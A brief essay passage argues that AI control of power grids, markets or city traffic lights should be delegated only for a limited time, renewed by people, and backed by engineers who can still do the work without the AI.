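Revocable delegation suits power grids and financial markets, where waiting for a person could cause harm. The right to recall a machine is worth little if nobody can use it, so the delegation should expire unless people renew it, and people should practise doing the work without the machine. A city that hands its traffic lights to an AI for five years needs to keep some engineers who can operate them, or it will have to renew the contract even if the AI has performed badly.
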